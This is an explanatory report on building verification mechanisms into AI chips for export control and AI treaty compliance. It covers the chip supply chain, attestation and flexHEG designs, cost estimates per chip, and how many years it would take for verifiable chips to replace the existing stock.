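# Building Verification into AI Chips: What It Costs and Whose Agreement It Needs

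## How AI chips are made and where verification can be placed

AI chips are processors built for training and running large AI models. Nvidia's data-center GPUs are the best known, but Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei also design AI chips. Large models need thousands of these chips at a time, and chips are physical objects that can't be copied or sent electronically like data or algorithms. Governments and researchers have therefore proposed building in features that would let others verify facts about a chip, such as which country it is in or what program it ran. Export officials could use these features to catch smuggling, and parties to an AI treaty could use them to check each other's compliance.

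A government or treaty partner that wants verification built into AI chips must rely mostly on a handful of private companies to do it. These companies work in sequence, and a later one cannot add a circuit that an earlier one left out of the chip.

"Verification" here means checking that a party's claims about its AI chips or their use are true. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, uses the word in the same way for states that assess each other's compliance with an agreement. Chip engineers use it to mean testing a design before manufacture to make sure that the circuits do what the specification requires, which is more clearly called "design testing". The two overlap only when someone adds a verification circuit to a chip, because that circuit has to pass design testing like every other part.

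### The path of one chip

A chip designer starts with the architecture: how many computing units the chip will have, how they reach memory, how the chip connects to neighboring chips, and which security circuits it will include. Anyone who wants a new verification circuit has to get it into this plan. Engineers then describe the circuits in a specialized programming language, and software turns that description into a layout of tens of billions of transistors or more. They test the design as they work, doing much of the testing in simulation.

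Nvidia dominates this stage. In the last quarter of 2025 it shipped computing power equal to 2.96 million of its H100 chips, about 65.5% of the combined total for five large designers, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google followed with 976,000 H100 equivalents, then AMD with 226,000, Amazon with 221,000 and Huawei with 132,000. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia also accounts for over 60% of all existing AI computing power. Some designers have partners. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that Google, for example, pays suppliers such as Broadcom for its TPU chips, so a change to a TPU could involve two companies before it reached a factory.

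The next step is tape-out, when the designer sends the finished layout to the factory that will make the chip, called a fab. The fab has a mask set made, which is a set of patterned plates used to print that one design. Changing the circuits after this point requires new masks and another pass through the factory.

Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips outside China. It is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC held a record 72.5% of the world foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). South Korea's Samsung came second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%, according to 蘇's *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (2026). These figures cover all foundry work, including simple chips for televisions, so they understate TSMC's position in AI. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of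 the most advanced manufacturing processes at about 90%. Further up the supply chain, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns.

The fab prints the circuits onto a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. A die cannot do much AI work until it has fast memory next to it. That memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that three companies make. SK hynix took 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to figures from Counterpoint Research reported by Jie (2026), in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

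Packaging joins the logic die to the memory stacks. TSMC's method, CoWoS, sets them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together take roughly 80–85% of CoWoS output. TSMC is slightly less dominant in packaging than in fabrication. Its packaging lines have been so full that some orders have gone to SPIL, Amkor and Intel, according to TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026).

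Epoch AI found that the same four designers used only about 11% of the world's most advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, because phone, PC and networking chips are made on the same lines. HBM and advanced packaging, however, go almost entirely to AI. A rule covering what leaves the advanced packaging lines would therefore affect little besides AI chips, whereas one covering everything that leaves TSMC's advanced fabs would also affect the chips for a great many phones.

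Server builders such as Foxconn, Quanta and Supermicro then mount the packaged chips on boards and add power supplies, network cards and cooling. Nvidia specifies much of this hardware too. Finally, the servers go into data centers, where ownership is again concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

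China has a partly separate supply chain, in which Huawei designs the chips and relies chiefly on SMIC to make them. An agreement that covered only Nvidia and TSMC would leave that chain out. Harack and colleagues expect that a new on-chip mechanism for a treaty might need both Nvidia and Huawei to participate actively.

### What there is to verify

Proposals differ in what they want a chip to prove. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe several possibilities, which come down to four kinds of fact:

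- Location. Export rules depend on which country a chip is in. A server at a known place can send the chip a coded challenge and time the reply; since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply sets a limit on how far away the chip can be.
- Amount of computation. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Regulators had no independent way to count them.
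- What ran. This covers the program, the training data and the model, and whether the model that a company tested is the one it later put into service.
- Cluster configuration, meaning how many chips work together and over what connections. Training a leading model takes a large number of chips with very fast links between them.

Proving any of these about a known chip does not rule out undeclared computing elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, divides verification into checking the uses of computing power that a party has declared and making sure that there are no undeclared ones. Undeclared uses could take place in a known data center or a hidden one. A circuit on a chip helps a great deal with declared uses and with known data centers, but much less with a hidden facility whose owner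 does not intend to let anyone query the chips.

The size of that gap depends on how well outsiders can count chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unidentified owners. They argue that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, because a small facility looks like any other building.

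### Roots of trust, signed firmware and attestation

Most schemes for getting a chip to prove something rely on digital signatures. The owner of a secret key signs a message with it, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the message since. The public key does not reveal the secret one.

Chip designers already control which firmware a chip can run by signing each release. Firmware is the low-level code that runs a chip, and the designer can update it after sale. When the chip starts, a small protected circuit called the root of trust checks the signature against a public key fixed in the hardware, and the chip does not run firmware that fails the check. The chip's owner can therefore install only versions the designer has signed. If the system works as intended, no one but the designer can change how the chip behaves at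 this level, not even a government.

The root of trust also holds a secret key of its own, different for every chip. With that key the chip can produce an attestation, a signed statement about its identity or state that an outsider can check from a distance. The exchange goes roughly like this:

1. While the chip starts up, the root of trust computes a short fingerprint of each piece of code that loads. Changing the code even slightly gives a different fingerprint.
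2. The outsider sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the random number together with the fingerprints and sends back the result. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot replay an old answer.
4. The outsider checks the signature, using a certificate in which the designer vouches that this key belongs to a genuine chip. Then the outsider compares the fingerprints with those of approved code.

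Confidential computing, which builds on attestation, is a set of hardware features that hide code and data from the machine's operator while attesting to what is running. Nvidia has included it in its data-center chips since the H100. A treaty partner could in principle use it to confirm that an agreed test had run on a secret model without seeing the model.

All of this depends on the chip's key staying secret. An owner who extracts the key can use an ordinary computer to impersonate the chip and sign anything. Someone who copies keys during manufacture can do the same for a whole batch of chips. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest that the parties might have to check the supply chain together and have inspectors present when the hardware is installed. The outsider also has to trust the designer, which issues the certificates and signs the firmware.

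### Four places to put it

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sorts possible changes to an AI chip into software, firmware, retrofitted hardware and integrated hardware. The same categories work for verification in general.

| Placement | Information within reach | Who has to cooperate | Chips already sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Job records, program files and usage figures from the operator's own machines | The data center operator; the chip designer if drivers must change | Yes |
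| Firmware | The chip's identity, its built-in counters and sensors, and the timing of its replies | The chip designer, which holds the signing key; the operator, who installs the update | Yes, if the chip has the circuits that the new firmware needs |
| Device on the board or server | Data passing between chips or servers; power use | The data center owner, the device's maker and the parties that vet the device | Yes, though the strongest versions need new hardware around the chip |
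| Silicon | Potentially everything the chip does | The chip designer and the foundry it employs | No, apart from features the chip already has |

Verification software is the easiest kind of verification to install, but also the easiest to fake, because the operator controls the machine. The operator can edit the logs, or run the monitoring program on one set of servers and the forbidden job on another. Software evidence is much stronger when an attestation from the chip supports it, but it then depends on the chip's hardware.

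The designer's signature makes firmware harder to tamper with, but firmware can only use what is already on the chip. If the designer didn't include a reliable counter of operations, no update can add one, although new firmware may be able to use the chip's existing key to answer location challenges. One company's consent matters more for firmware than for any other placement, because the designer can refuse to sign it.

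Attached devices partly avoid the need to rely on that company. Baker and colleagues describe two kinds. A network tap intercepts the data that passes between chips, so that analysts can compare it with what the operator declared. An analog sensor measures a physical quantity such as power use, from which analysts estimate how much computing took place. They then rerun samples of the declared work on trusted machines and check whether the declared jobs account for the estimated total.

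The operator does not have to hand over its secrets for this. Harack and colleagues propose network equipment that sends the other party cryptographic commitments, short strings that identify the data without revealing it. The operator can later load the real data into a neutral data center, where the strings are used to prove that it is the same data and agreed tests can run in private. Chips that work closely together exchange so much data that Harack and colleagues consider recording every link impractical. They suggest monitoring the traffic at the edges of a group of chips or of the whole data center. An operator could still try to hide information in that traffic, for instance in the last digits of numbers that look like noise.

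In theory, a circuit built into the chip avoids all of these blind spots because it sits where the computing happens. Baker and colleagues say on-chip features give the most transparency into how a chip is used, and think these features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. They also warn that people will probably still be able to circumvent both on-chip features and attached devices until research and infrastructure advance substantially.

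The last two placements can overlap. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, combines a processor that checks what an AI chip is doing with an enclosure that protects the equipment from tampering. Designers could build it into a future chip, or engineers could fit a version around an existing one. Baker and colleagues count flexHEGs as off-chip devices.

Some verification methods require no change to the equipment. Inspectors can visit data centers, and governments can protect whistleblowers or rely on their intelligence agencies. These older methods appear most often in proposals for international AI agreements. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors. Only four include on-chip verification, and the same four include off-chip devices.

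### The usual claim about silicon

People who discuss these options often assume that silicon gives the strongest assurance at the highest cost, and that everything else is a cheaper, weaker substitute. The first assumption has considerable support. An advanced chip is so intricate that most attackers can't alter its circuits after manufacture, and a circuit on the chip can enforce a rule as well as report on it, for example by slowing the chip down when a license expires.

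How much assurance a chip can give depends on who is relying on it. A US export official who trusts Nvidia can largely accept a signed statement from an Nvidia chip. A Chinese treaty inspector has no good way to find out whether the chip contains something else. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to examine a finished leading-edge chip in full without destroying it. Nor can anyone prove that two chips are identical, so taking apart a sample reveals little about the rest. TSMC and Nvidia could in principle let foreign inspectors watch the design and manufacture, but that would expose trade secrets that both companies depend on. A network tap can be a much simpler chip from an older fab, which both sides can inspect or even build together. Between rivals, then, a network tap might give more assurance than verification built into the AI chip, even though the tap has access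 to less.

The second half of the claim depends on which circuits are meant. Harack and colleagues distinguish new on-chip mechanisms, which would take years to make up a meaningful share of the world's AI chips, from features such as confidential computing that designers have already included for their own customers. Using an existing circuit requires no tape-out and may require little more than firmware and permission. Attached devices can look inexpensive individually, but someone still has to manufacture, vet and install them across thousands of servers, and build trusted machines for the analysis. "Cost" also includes money, delay and the difficulty of getting companies to agree, and there is no reason to expect the same placement to be worst on all three.

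## The cost of adding a verification unit to a leading-edge chip

Petrie and Aarne consider several places to put a flexHEG's guarantee processor, which does the checking. Putting it on the AI chip itself requires the most work from the chip designer. They expect this option to give the best security and data access, but to take years to reach each type of chip.

### What the designer would add

The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer with its own security features. Petrie and Aarne want it to refuse unsigned or outdated firmware, generate secure random numbers and store months of logs. Several of its cores would run the same instructions and compare results, which would make it harder for an attacker to disturb one unnoticed. They would like the processor to be fast enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which provides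 about 0.5% of the chip's computing power, though they say a slower processor could work.

To check anything useful, this processor needs connections to several parts of the AI chip:

- The high-bandwidth memory holds the model, so reading it would let the processor check claims about the model's structure.
- The chip's instructions and built-in counters show what kind of computation is running and how much.
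- Traffic between chips shows how they divide up a job. A single chip in a huge training run may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication.

In the strongest design, which Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, everything entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor or a buffer that the processor can read. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first report in the same series, the guarantee processor would also encrypt and authenticate outgoing data, so that only the intended recipient could read it. The unit therefore has to hold secret keys and keep them from the chip's owner.

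The interlock's position determines how fast it must be. Petrie and Aarne put an H100's memory traffic at about 3,000 gigabytes per second. NVLink, which connects nearby Nvidia chips, carries 900, and the PCIe connection toward the wider network carries 128. An interlock beside the memory could monitor the most traffic, but it would slow the whole chip if it could not handle traffic at that speed.

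### Engineering, design testing and masks

Estimates of the cost of designing a leading-edge chip vary widely. Krishna, Krishna and Chin's *Design Conductor* (2026) gives a common figure of well over $400 million, with a design time of 18 to 36 months. Their company, Verkor, develops AI that designs chips, so it has a reason to emphasize how expensive the usual process is. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, says only that a new design costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

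The consultancy IBS has a higher estimate of $725 million for a fairly large 2-nanometer chip, including about $314 million for software and $154 million for design testing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. But IBS has cut its estimates before. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?* reports that its figure for 16- and 14-nanometer chips fell from about $310 million in 2014 to $106 million in 2018. A similar reduction would lower its 2018 estimate for a 5-nanometer chip from $542 million to about $280 million. ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes* describes IBS's figures as maximum costs.

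All these figures are for a whole chip, which the designer would be developing anyway. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the guarantee processor alone would take 10 to 40 person-years of design work, or $5 million to $20 million at an assumed $500,000 per person-year. Connecting it to the rest of the chip would add to the cost, but they do not estimate that separately.

Much of the extra work would be design testing. Wong and colleagues say testing accounts for up to 70% of total effort on some projects, while Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 engineers and managers, puts it at about half of project time. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a small security circuit obeys a rule, such as never releasing a key, but Wong and colleagues note that these proofs become impractical for circuits that move large amounts of data. The key store might therefore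 be fairly easy to test, and the interlock much harder.

A verification unit adds little to the cost of masks if it is in the design from the beginning, because the designer has to buy a set anyway. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) estimates that a 2-nanometer set costs over $30 million. The designer would pay for another set only if a fault in the unit required one. Some faults can be fixed by changing just a few masks, particularly if engineers have left spare circuits on the chip that they can connect later.

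Most chips need a second version anyway. Only 14% of projects got a working chip on the first attempt in 2024, the lowest share in two decades, according to Wilson Research Group's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024). Siemens EDA reports that the rate has fallen further since. Designers could therefore often fix the verification unit in a revision they already needed. A fault is expensive when engineers find it after they have fixed everything else. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) finds that security and firmware problems have become more visible among the reasons for revisions. A guarantee processor would bring more of both.

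### Chip area and lost yield

The guarantee processor would take up 0.5% of the chip if its share of the area matched its share of the computing power. Encryption circuits would need additional space. Krishna and colleagues used their AI system to design one that measures about a third of a millimeter on each side and encrypts 50 gigabytes per second. Eighteen copies could handle an H100's NVLink traffic in about 2 square millimeters, or about 0.2% of the largest die that a lithography machine can print in one exposure (26 by 33 millimeters, or 858 square millimeters). A longer key and authentication would need more space, and encrypting the memory traffic would take more than three times as much space as encrypting the NVLink traffic. The comparison is rough because the encryption circuit exists only as a computer layout for a generic 7-nanometer process. Still, 1% of the die seems a reasonable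 allowance for the guarantee processor and NVLink encryption together.

Aghanoury, Ghosh and Sehatbakhsh (2025), in *Security Helper Chiplets*, give a simple formula for the manufacturing cost of security circuits on a single die:

cost = security's share of the area × (wafer price ÷ dies per wafer) ÷ share of dies that work

A 2-nanometer wafer costs about $30,000, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025). If a wafer holds 60 very large dies and half of them work, each good die costs $1,000, and 1% of that is $10.

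Defects in the verification unit itself are a separate problem. Designers can turn off a faulty computing unit and sell the chip with the remaining ones enabled; Wong and colleagues say that Nvidia's GPUs almost never have all their units enabled. But if the rules required a working guarantee processor, a chip with a broken one would be unsellable. Assuming a plausible rate of one defect per 10 square centimeters, a guarantee processor covering 1% of the largest die would have a defect in slightly under 1% of chips. A spare copy of its most important circuits would reduce the loss but take up more room.

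The $10 estimate also assumes that the die can grow. If the die is already at its maximum size, the verification unit takes space from circuits that the customer is paying for. If the chip sells for $30,000 (an assumed round price), losing 1% of its computing power reduces its value by about $300. This probably overstates the loss, since some of the computing units are spares.

### Putting the security circuits on a separate die

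Another option is a chiplet, a small separate die that the packaging company joins to the main one. Aghanoury and colleagues modeled the cost of using one for security circuits in general. A separate die adds assembly costs and the risk of a bad connection, but the designer can use an older manufacturing process for it. They assumed a 65-nanometer process for the security chiplet and a 7-nanometer process for designs with the security circuits built into the main die.

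The main saving is that several products can share one chiplet design. In their model, the design cost per chip is approximately

(D ÷ V) × (k × u + r × (1 − u))

where D is the cost of one design, V the number of chips, k the number of product variants, u the fraction of design work that variants cannot share and r a factor for how hard the rest is to reuse. With their values of 10% for u and 1 for r, six variants cost 1.5 times as much to design as one. Without sharing, they would cost six times as much. Once they included manufacturing, the chiplet approach became cheaper overall with more than six variants.

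That threshold may not apply to AI chips. The smallest chip in the model measured 20 square millimeters, a tiny fraction of the size of a large GPU. AI chips also already use the advanced packaging that a chiplet needs, which should make a chiplet relatively cheaper for Nvidia.

A chiplet can't do every job. Aghanoury and colleagues simulated standard test programs, adding a short delay each time the security hardware had to check something. Their results suggest that checks on frequent events should stay on the main die, while checks on occasional events can move to a chiplet. In a flexHEG, the keys, logs and certificate signing could probably go on a chiplet, but the circuit that reads the data as it passes would have to stay close to the data.

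### Power, cooling and false alarms

Petrie and Aarne's order-of-magnitude estimate is that an H100 using its ordinary computing circuits would need about 3% of its computing power and energy to encrypt its NVLink traffic, 11% to encrypt its memory traffic, and 0.5% to encrypt its PCIe traffic. Dedicated circuits should need less. For a chip that draws 1,200 watts, as Nvidia's B200 can, 3% is 36 watts.

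The flexHEG's protective enclosure makes it harder to remove the chip's heat. If the enclosure sits between the chip and the cooling plate, it has to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. If it also surrounds the cooling plate, air or liquid has to pass through it. Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that lets air through without leaving a straight path for tools, or a sealed liquid loop that passes its heat to a second loop outside.

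Technicians also could not open the enclosure for ordinary repairs. If it held several chips, operators might have to include spares so the system kept working after a few failures.

A false tamper alarm could cost far more than the sensor that raised it, because some of the designs that Petrie and Aarne discuss respond to tampering by destroying the chip, for instance with a surge of voltage or a small amount of material that burns intensely. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate of false alarms would cause trouble in a cluster of thousands of chips. In a cluster of 100,000, one false alarm per chip per century would mean about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day.

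Verification does not require self-destruction. Petrie and Aarne think the enclosure only needs to show evidence of tampering afterward, as long as inspectors would notice tampering with a large number of devices. A false alarm would then lead to an inspection or a replacement seal. Self-destruction matters when the chip has to enforce a future promise against an owner who no longer cares about getting caught.

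### Letting outsiders check the design

A foreign government would want evidence that the unit contains no hidden controls and that the designer has not left a way around it. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the guarantee processor's design so that auditors can study it and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Publishing the design does not have to reveal how the rest of the AI chip works, provided the processor is a distinct block with clear boundaries.

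The interlock treats the AI chip as a black box, so auditors can concentrate on what crosses the boundary. Checking circuits spread throughout the chip would be harder for an attacker to disable, but auditors would need to see much more of the proprietary design.

Nvidia might not be free to show all of that design. According to Wong and colleagues, companies typically write only 20–30% of the circuit code in a modern complex chip specifically for that chip. The rest includes older designs and blocks licensed from other companies. The layout also relies on confidential information from the foundry, so a full audit could need permission from TSMC and several suppliers. No one can reliably estimate the cost of revealing the design, and a company with valuable secrets might refuse to do so regardless of the compensation offered.

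### What a delay would cost

Designers choose a chip's main features early and later freeze the circuit description, allowing only controlled corrections from then on. Krishna and colleagues call last-minute circuit changes the most expensive and painful part of the process. If the first chips from the fab have a problem, engineers have to find it, correct the design and wait for more chips. Wong and colleagues say that fabrication takes three to four months and that a three-month delay can cost billions of dollars.

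A mask change to Nvidia's Blackwell chips illustrates the possible costs, although it had nothing to do with verification. Nvidia made the change in 2024 because too few of the chips it produced were usable. Chief executive Jensen Huang told analysts that the chip worked and needed no functional changes, according to Fierce Sensors. Shipments still slipped. Fortune (2024) reported that they would start in the fourth quarter, at the late end of the period Nvidia had announced. Game Industry Library, which summarizes company filings, links $908 million in inventory provisions to low-yielding Blackwell material after the mask change.

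Nvidia's data-center revenue still rose 16% from the previous quarter, to $26.3 billion, according to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2024), and the company forecast further growth in total revenue for the next quarter. Customers kept buying the older Hopper chips, and Data Center Dynamics reported that Nvidia expected to ship more of them while it prepared Blackwell.

A delay mostly postpones sales, because a company that has planned a data center around Nvidia's hardware and software cannot easily switch at short notice. It may wait or buy the previous generation, and Nvidia can use some of its reserved manufacturing capacity for those older chips.

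Some of the revenue is lost for good, though. The older chips may sell for less, and the new one has less time on the market before its successor arrives. Customers with buildings and electricity ready may also buy from AMD or Google. Nvidia had stronger alternatives to offer than its rivals did in 2024, so another delay may lose more sales than Blackwell's did.

### A worked example

As a deliberate overestimate, suppose that Nvidia charged $430 million to the verification unit, as if it had designed an entire chip just to add it. Spread over an assumed five million chips, that comes to $86 each. Even IBS's figure of $725 million would come to only $145 each. A smaller designer that sold 100,000 chips would have to recover $4,300 from each to cover the same $430 million.

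For Nvidia, $430 million is a small sum. Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, about 93% of its $115.8 billion total, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At that rate, about $8.3 billion a week, the business brings in $430 million in under nine hours. The sum is also less than 5% of the roughly $9.2 billion that Nvidia expected to spend on operations that quarter.

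The table compares the main costs on the same scale, using a price of $30,000 per chip. The amounts are illustrative and depend on the stated assumptions.

| Cost | Assumption | Per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Design and testing | $430 million across five million chips | $86 |
| Extra mask set | One set at $30 million | $6 |
| Lost computing power | 1% of the chip's value | $300 |
| Electricity | 36 watts for five years at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | $126 |
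| False alarms | One chip in 1,000 destroyed during its working life | $30 |
| Three-month delay | 5% of a quarter's data-center gross profit lost permanently | About $800 |

The last row applies Nvidia's overall gross margin of 74.8% to its data-center revenue. It probably overstates the effect of delaying one product, because that revenue also includes networking equipment and older chips. But the 5% permanent loss is a guess, and the true share could be higher.

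Delay is the largest cost if it happens. If a one-week delay permanently cost Nvidia about 7% of that week's sales, the lost gross profit would equal the entire $430 million. But a delay is not certain. With a 10% chance of the three-month delay in the table, the expected cost is about $80 per chip, close to the inflated design bill and well above the $4 or less implied by Petrie and Aarne's 10 to 40 person-years. The loss of computing power is more predictable, and the designer can reduce it by making the unit smaller.

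For Nvidia, schedule risk is likely to matter more than the engineering budget. Nvidia could limit this risk by including a switch that permanently disconnects a faulty unit, so that the chip could ship without verification. This would be easier for a unit that only reads data than for an interlock that all the data must cross. But chips with disconnected units would be unverifiable, and a treaty partner might suspect that some of the faults were contrived to avoid verification.

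### How much extra cost would be acceptable

Petrie and Aarne suggest that a cost increase of 1–2% might be tolerable in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level backing. They call these numbers a rough guess and do not base them on a survey or on prices that customers have accepted.

For a $30,000 chip, the three levels would be $300–600, $1,500 and $6,000. The $86 design charge is about 0.3% of the chip's price. Every row in the table except delay adds up to roughly $550, or 1.8%, near the top of the ordinary range. A three-month delay would raise the total to about 4.5%. Petrie and Aarne's design goals refer to the cost of the whole data center, which also includes buildings, networks and power equipment, so comparing the unit with the chip's price alone is a stricter test.

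A much cheaper unit may be possible. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processor cores for jobs such as security and chip management, and Petrie and Aarne note that some of these already have access to the memory controllers. If existing cores could do the checking, Nvidia might need new firmware and a few extra connections, but little additional chip area. Designers can also start from open security blocks such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. O'Gara and colleagues likewise think it plausible that verification features would add only a small percentage to the cost of these already expensive chips.

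Petrie and Aarne estimate that a serious outside program to develop a working flexHEG would cost $10 million to $100 million. It would start with a network card instead of the main AI chip, but designers could later adapt the guarantee processor for other locations. Spread over five million chips, the program would cost $2 to $20 per chip. Reusing Nvidia's existing cores could cost even less, but they are proprietary, so a foreign inspector would find it harder to confirm that they do only what Nvidia claims.

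## The time from a design change to a replaced stock of chips

For Nvidia, time is a bigger obstacle than money to adding a new verification circuit. Nvidia has to add the circuit to the next chip whose design is still open to changes, and chips with the circuit then take years to replace the ones without it.

### The next open design

Nvidia releases a new data-center chip architecture every one to two years, according to the forecasting essay *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*. Blackwell reached customers in late 2024, and its successor, Rubin, was entering volume production in August 2026. By then Nvidia was already shifting engineering and supply-chain resources to Feynman, due in the second half of 2028, according to *英伟达加速推进下代芯片架构* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site 快科技.

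Nvidia can add new circuits to Blackwell and Rubin only by paying for a revised version with new masks. It is probably also too late to add them to Rubin Ultra, a larger version of Rubin that Nvidia had planned for 2027. Feynman is therefore the first design that might still take a new circuit.

Nvidia does not publish the dates on which it freezes its designs, so outsiders have to estimate them by working backward from the launch. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that a major architectural change takes about three years from design to rollout. For Feynman, that work would have had to start in the second half of 2025. One practitioner estimated in 2026, based on conversations with semiconductor companies, that any change to the die takes more than two years. By that estimate, the deadline for Feynman would fall in the second half of 2026. A design time of 18 months, the shortest of the general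 industry figures, would give Nvidia until the first half of 2027.

As of December 2026, it is almost certainly too late to build an interlock that carries all of a chip's memory traffic into the first Feynman chips. Nvidia might still be able to add a small block with few connections if it had a finished, tested design. The public flexHEG work isn't close to that stage. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* says that funders gave flexHEG projects about $4 million in November 2024 and developers demonstrated an early prototype the same month, but no flexHEG projects were active when the essay was written.

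Feynman is also a hard chip to add anything to. IT之家's *消息称英伟达下一代 GPU“Feynman”使用台积电A16制程* (2026), citing the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes, reports that it will combine TSMC's new A16 process with vertically stacked dies, custom memory and optical connections inside the package. With so much changing at once, Nvidia has good reason to refuse more risk. The stacking might help, though, because Nvidia could add a separate security die later than it could add a circuit to the main die, provided it had reserved the connections.

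The packaging plans may not have been final in mid-2026. *Intel Foundry Securing Packaging & Wafer Deal With NVIDIA* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported in July that Intel was about to win packaging and wafer work for Feynman. A verification scheme could then need Intel's cooperation too.

If the first Feynman chips didn't include the circuit, Nvidia could put it in a later version of Feynman or wait for the next architecture. At Nvidia's usual pace, that would arrive in 2029 or 2030.

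### From the first chip to most of the computing power

Petrie and Aarne divide the wait for integrated hardware into two periods. They roughly estimate that designers would need 1 to 4 years to change all the leading AI chips. They use an Epoch AI analysis to estimate that older chips remain useful for frontier AI development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation launches. Adding the two ranges gives 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the designers start.

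If every designer had started in December 2026, that range would run from mid-2030 to late 2034. The early end is unrealistic for Nvidia, because it would require a changed chip on sale by the end of 2027, before Feynman. Older chips would drop out of frontier use between early 2031 and late 2032 if the first Feynman chips had the circuit, or between early 2032 and late 2034 if it first appeared in the architecture after Feynman.

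Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. Companies planned to build enormous data centers between 2025 and 2030, and AI developers may still be using the same hardware after 2030. Circuits built into the AI chip will arrive too late for most of those data centers.

### A model of replacement

The second period depends mainly on how fast companies add new chips. Suppose that the world's AI computing power grows *g*-fold each year, that a share *p* of the new computing power has the mechanism, and that nobody retires any old chips. After *t* years the stock is g<sup>t</sup> times its original size. The original chips, which all lack the mechanism, provide a fraction g<sup>−t</sup> of the total. Everything else is new, and a share *p* of it is verifiable. The unverifiable share is therefore

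1 − p(1 − g<sup>−t</sup>)

If the stock doubles every year, it is eight times as large after three years. The unverifiable share is then 12.5% if every new chip has the mechanism, and 30% if chips with the mechanism supply 80% of new computing power.

Actual growth has been faster. In an early 2025 analysis that Petrie and Aarne cite, Epoch AI found that the computing power of installed Nvidia chips was doubling every 10 months, which makes *g* about 2.3. The table uses this figure and, for comparison, a slower growth rate. The "Nvidia only" column assumes that Nvidia continues to ship 65.5% of the five large designers' new computing power, as it did in late 2025.

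| Years after launch | g = 2.3, all new chips | g = 2.3, 80% of new computing power | g = 2.3, Nvidia only | g = 1.5, all new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 55% | 63% | 67% |
| 2 | 19% | 35% | 47% | 44% |
| 3 | 8% | 27% | 40% | 30% |
| 4 | 4% | 23% | 37% | 20% |

In this model, old chips fall to 11% of all computing power after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years, the two ends of Petrie and Aarne's range.

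The unverifiable share can never fall below 1 − p. If only Nvidia takes part, that minimum is 34.5%. If Google, AMD and Amazon also took part, leaving out only Huawei, the minimum would be about 3%, and the share after three years would be 11% instead of 40%. After the first couple of years, recruiting the remaining designers lowers the share far more than waiting another year. The table somewhat understates the unverifiable share at the start, because Nvidia keeps selling an old generation while it increases production of a new one.

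Petrie and Aarne doubt that the stock can keep growing at this rate past 2030, because AI chips would need a significant fraction of the world's electricity production. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt find in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that a shortage of skilled people will limit manufacturing over the next decade, but they consider a significant expansion plausible. If the stock grew only 1.5-fold a year, the share of old chips would take about five and a half years to fall to 11% of the stock, twice as long as at the recent rate.

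An agreement to restrict AI could cause the same problem. Two of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include caps on chip production. If production stopped completely, *g* would equal 1 and the unverifiable share would stay at 100%. The governments would then have to rely on inspections, firmware and attached devices.

### The chips that remain

The number of old chips can stay the same while their share of the stock falls. When the stock has grown eightfold, the 12.5% that is old still includes every original chip. The model ignores retirements, so it somewhat overstates how many old chips remain in use, but a retired chip may also be resold to someone harder to trace.

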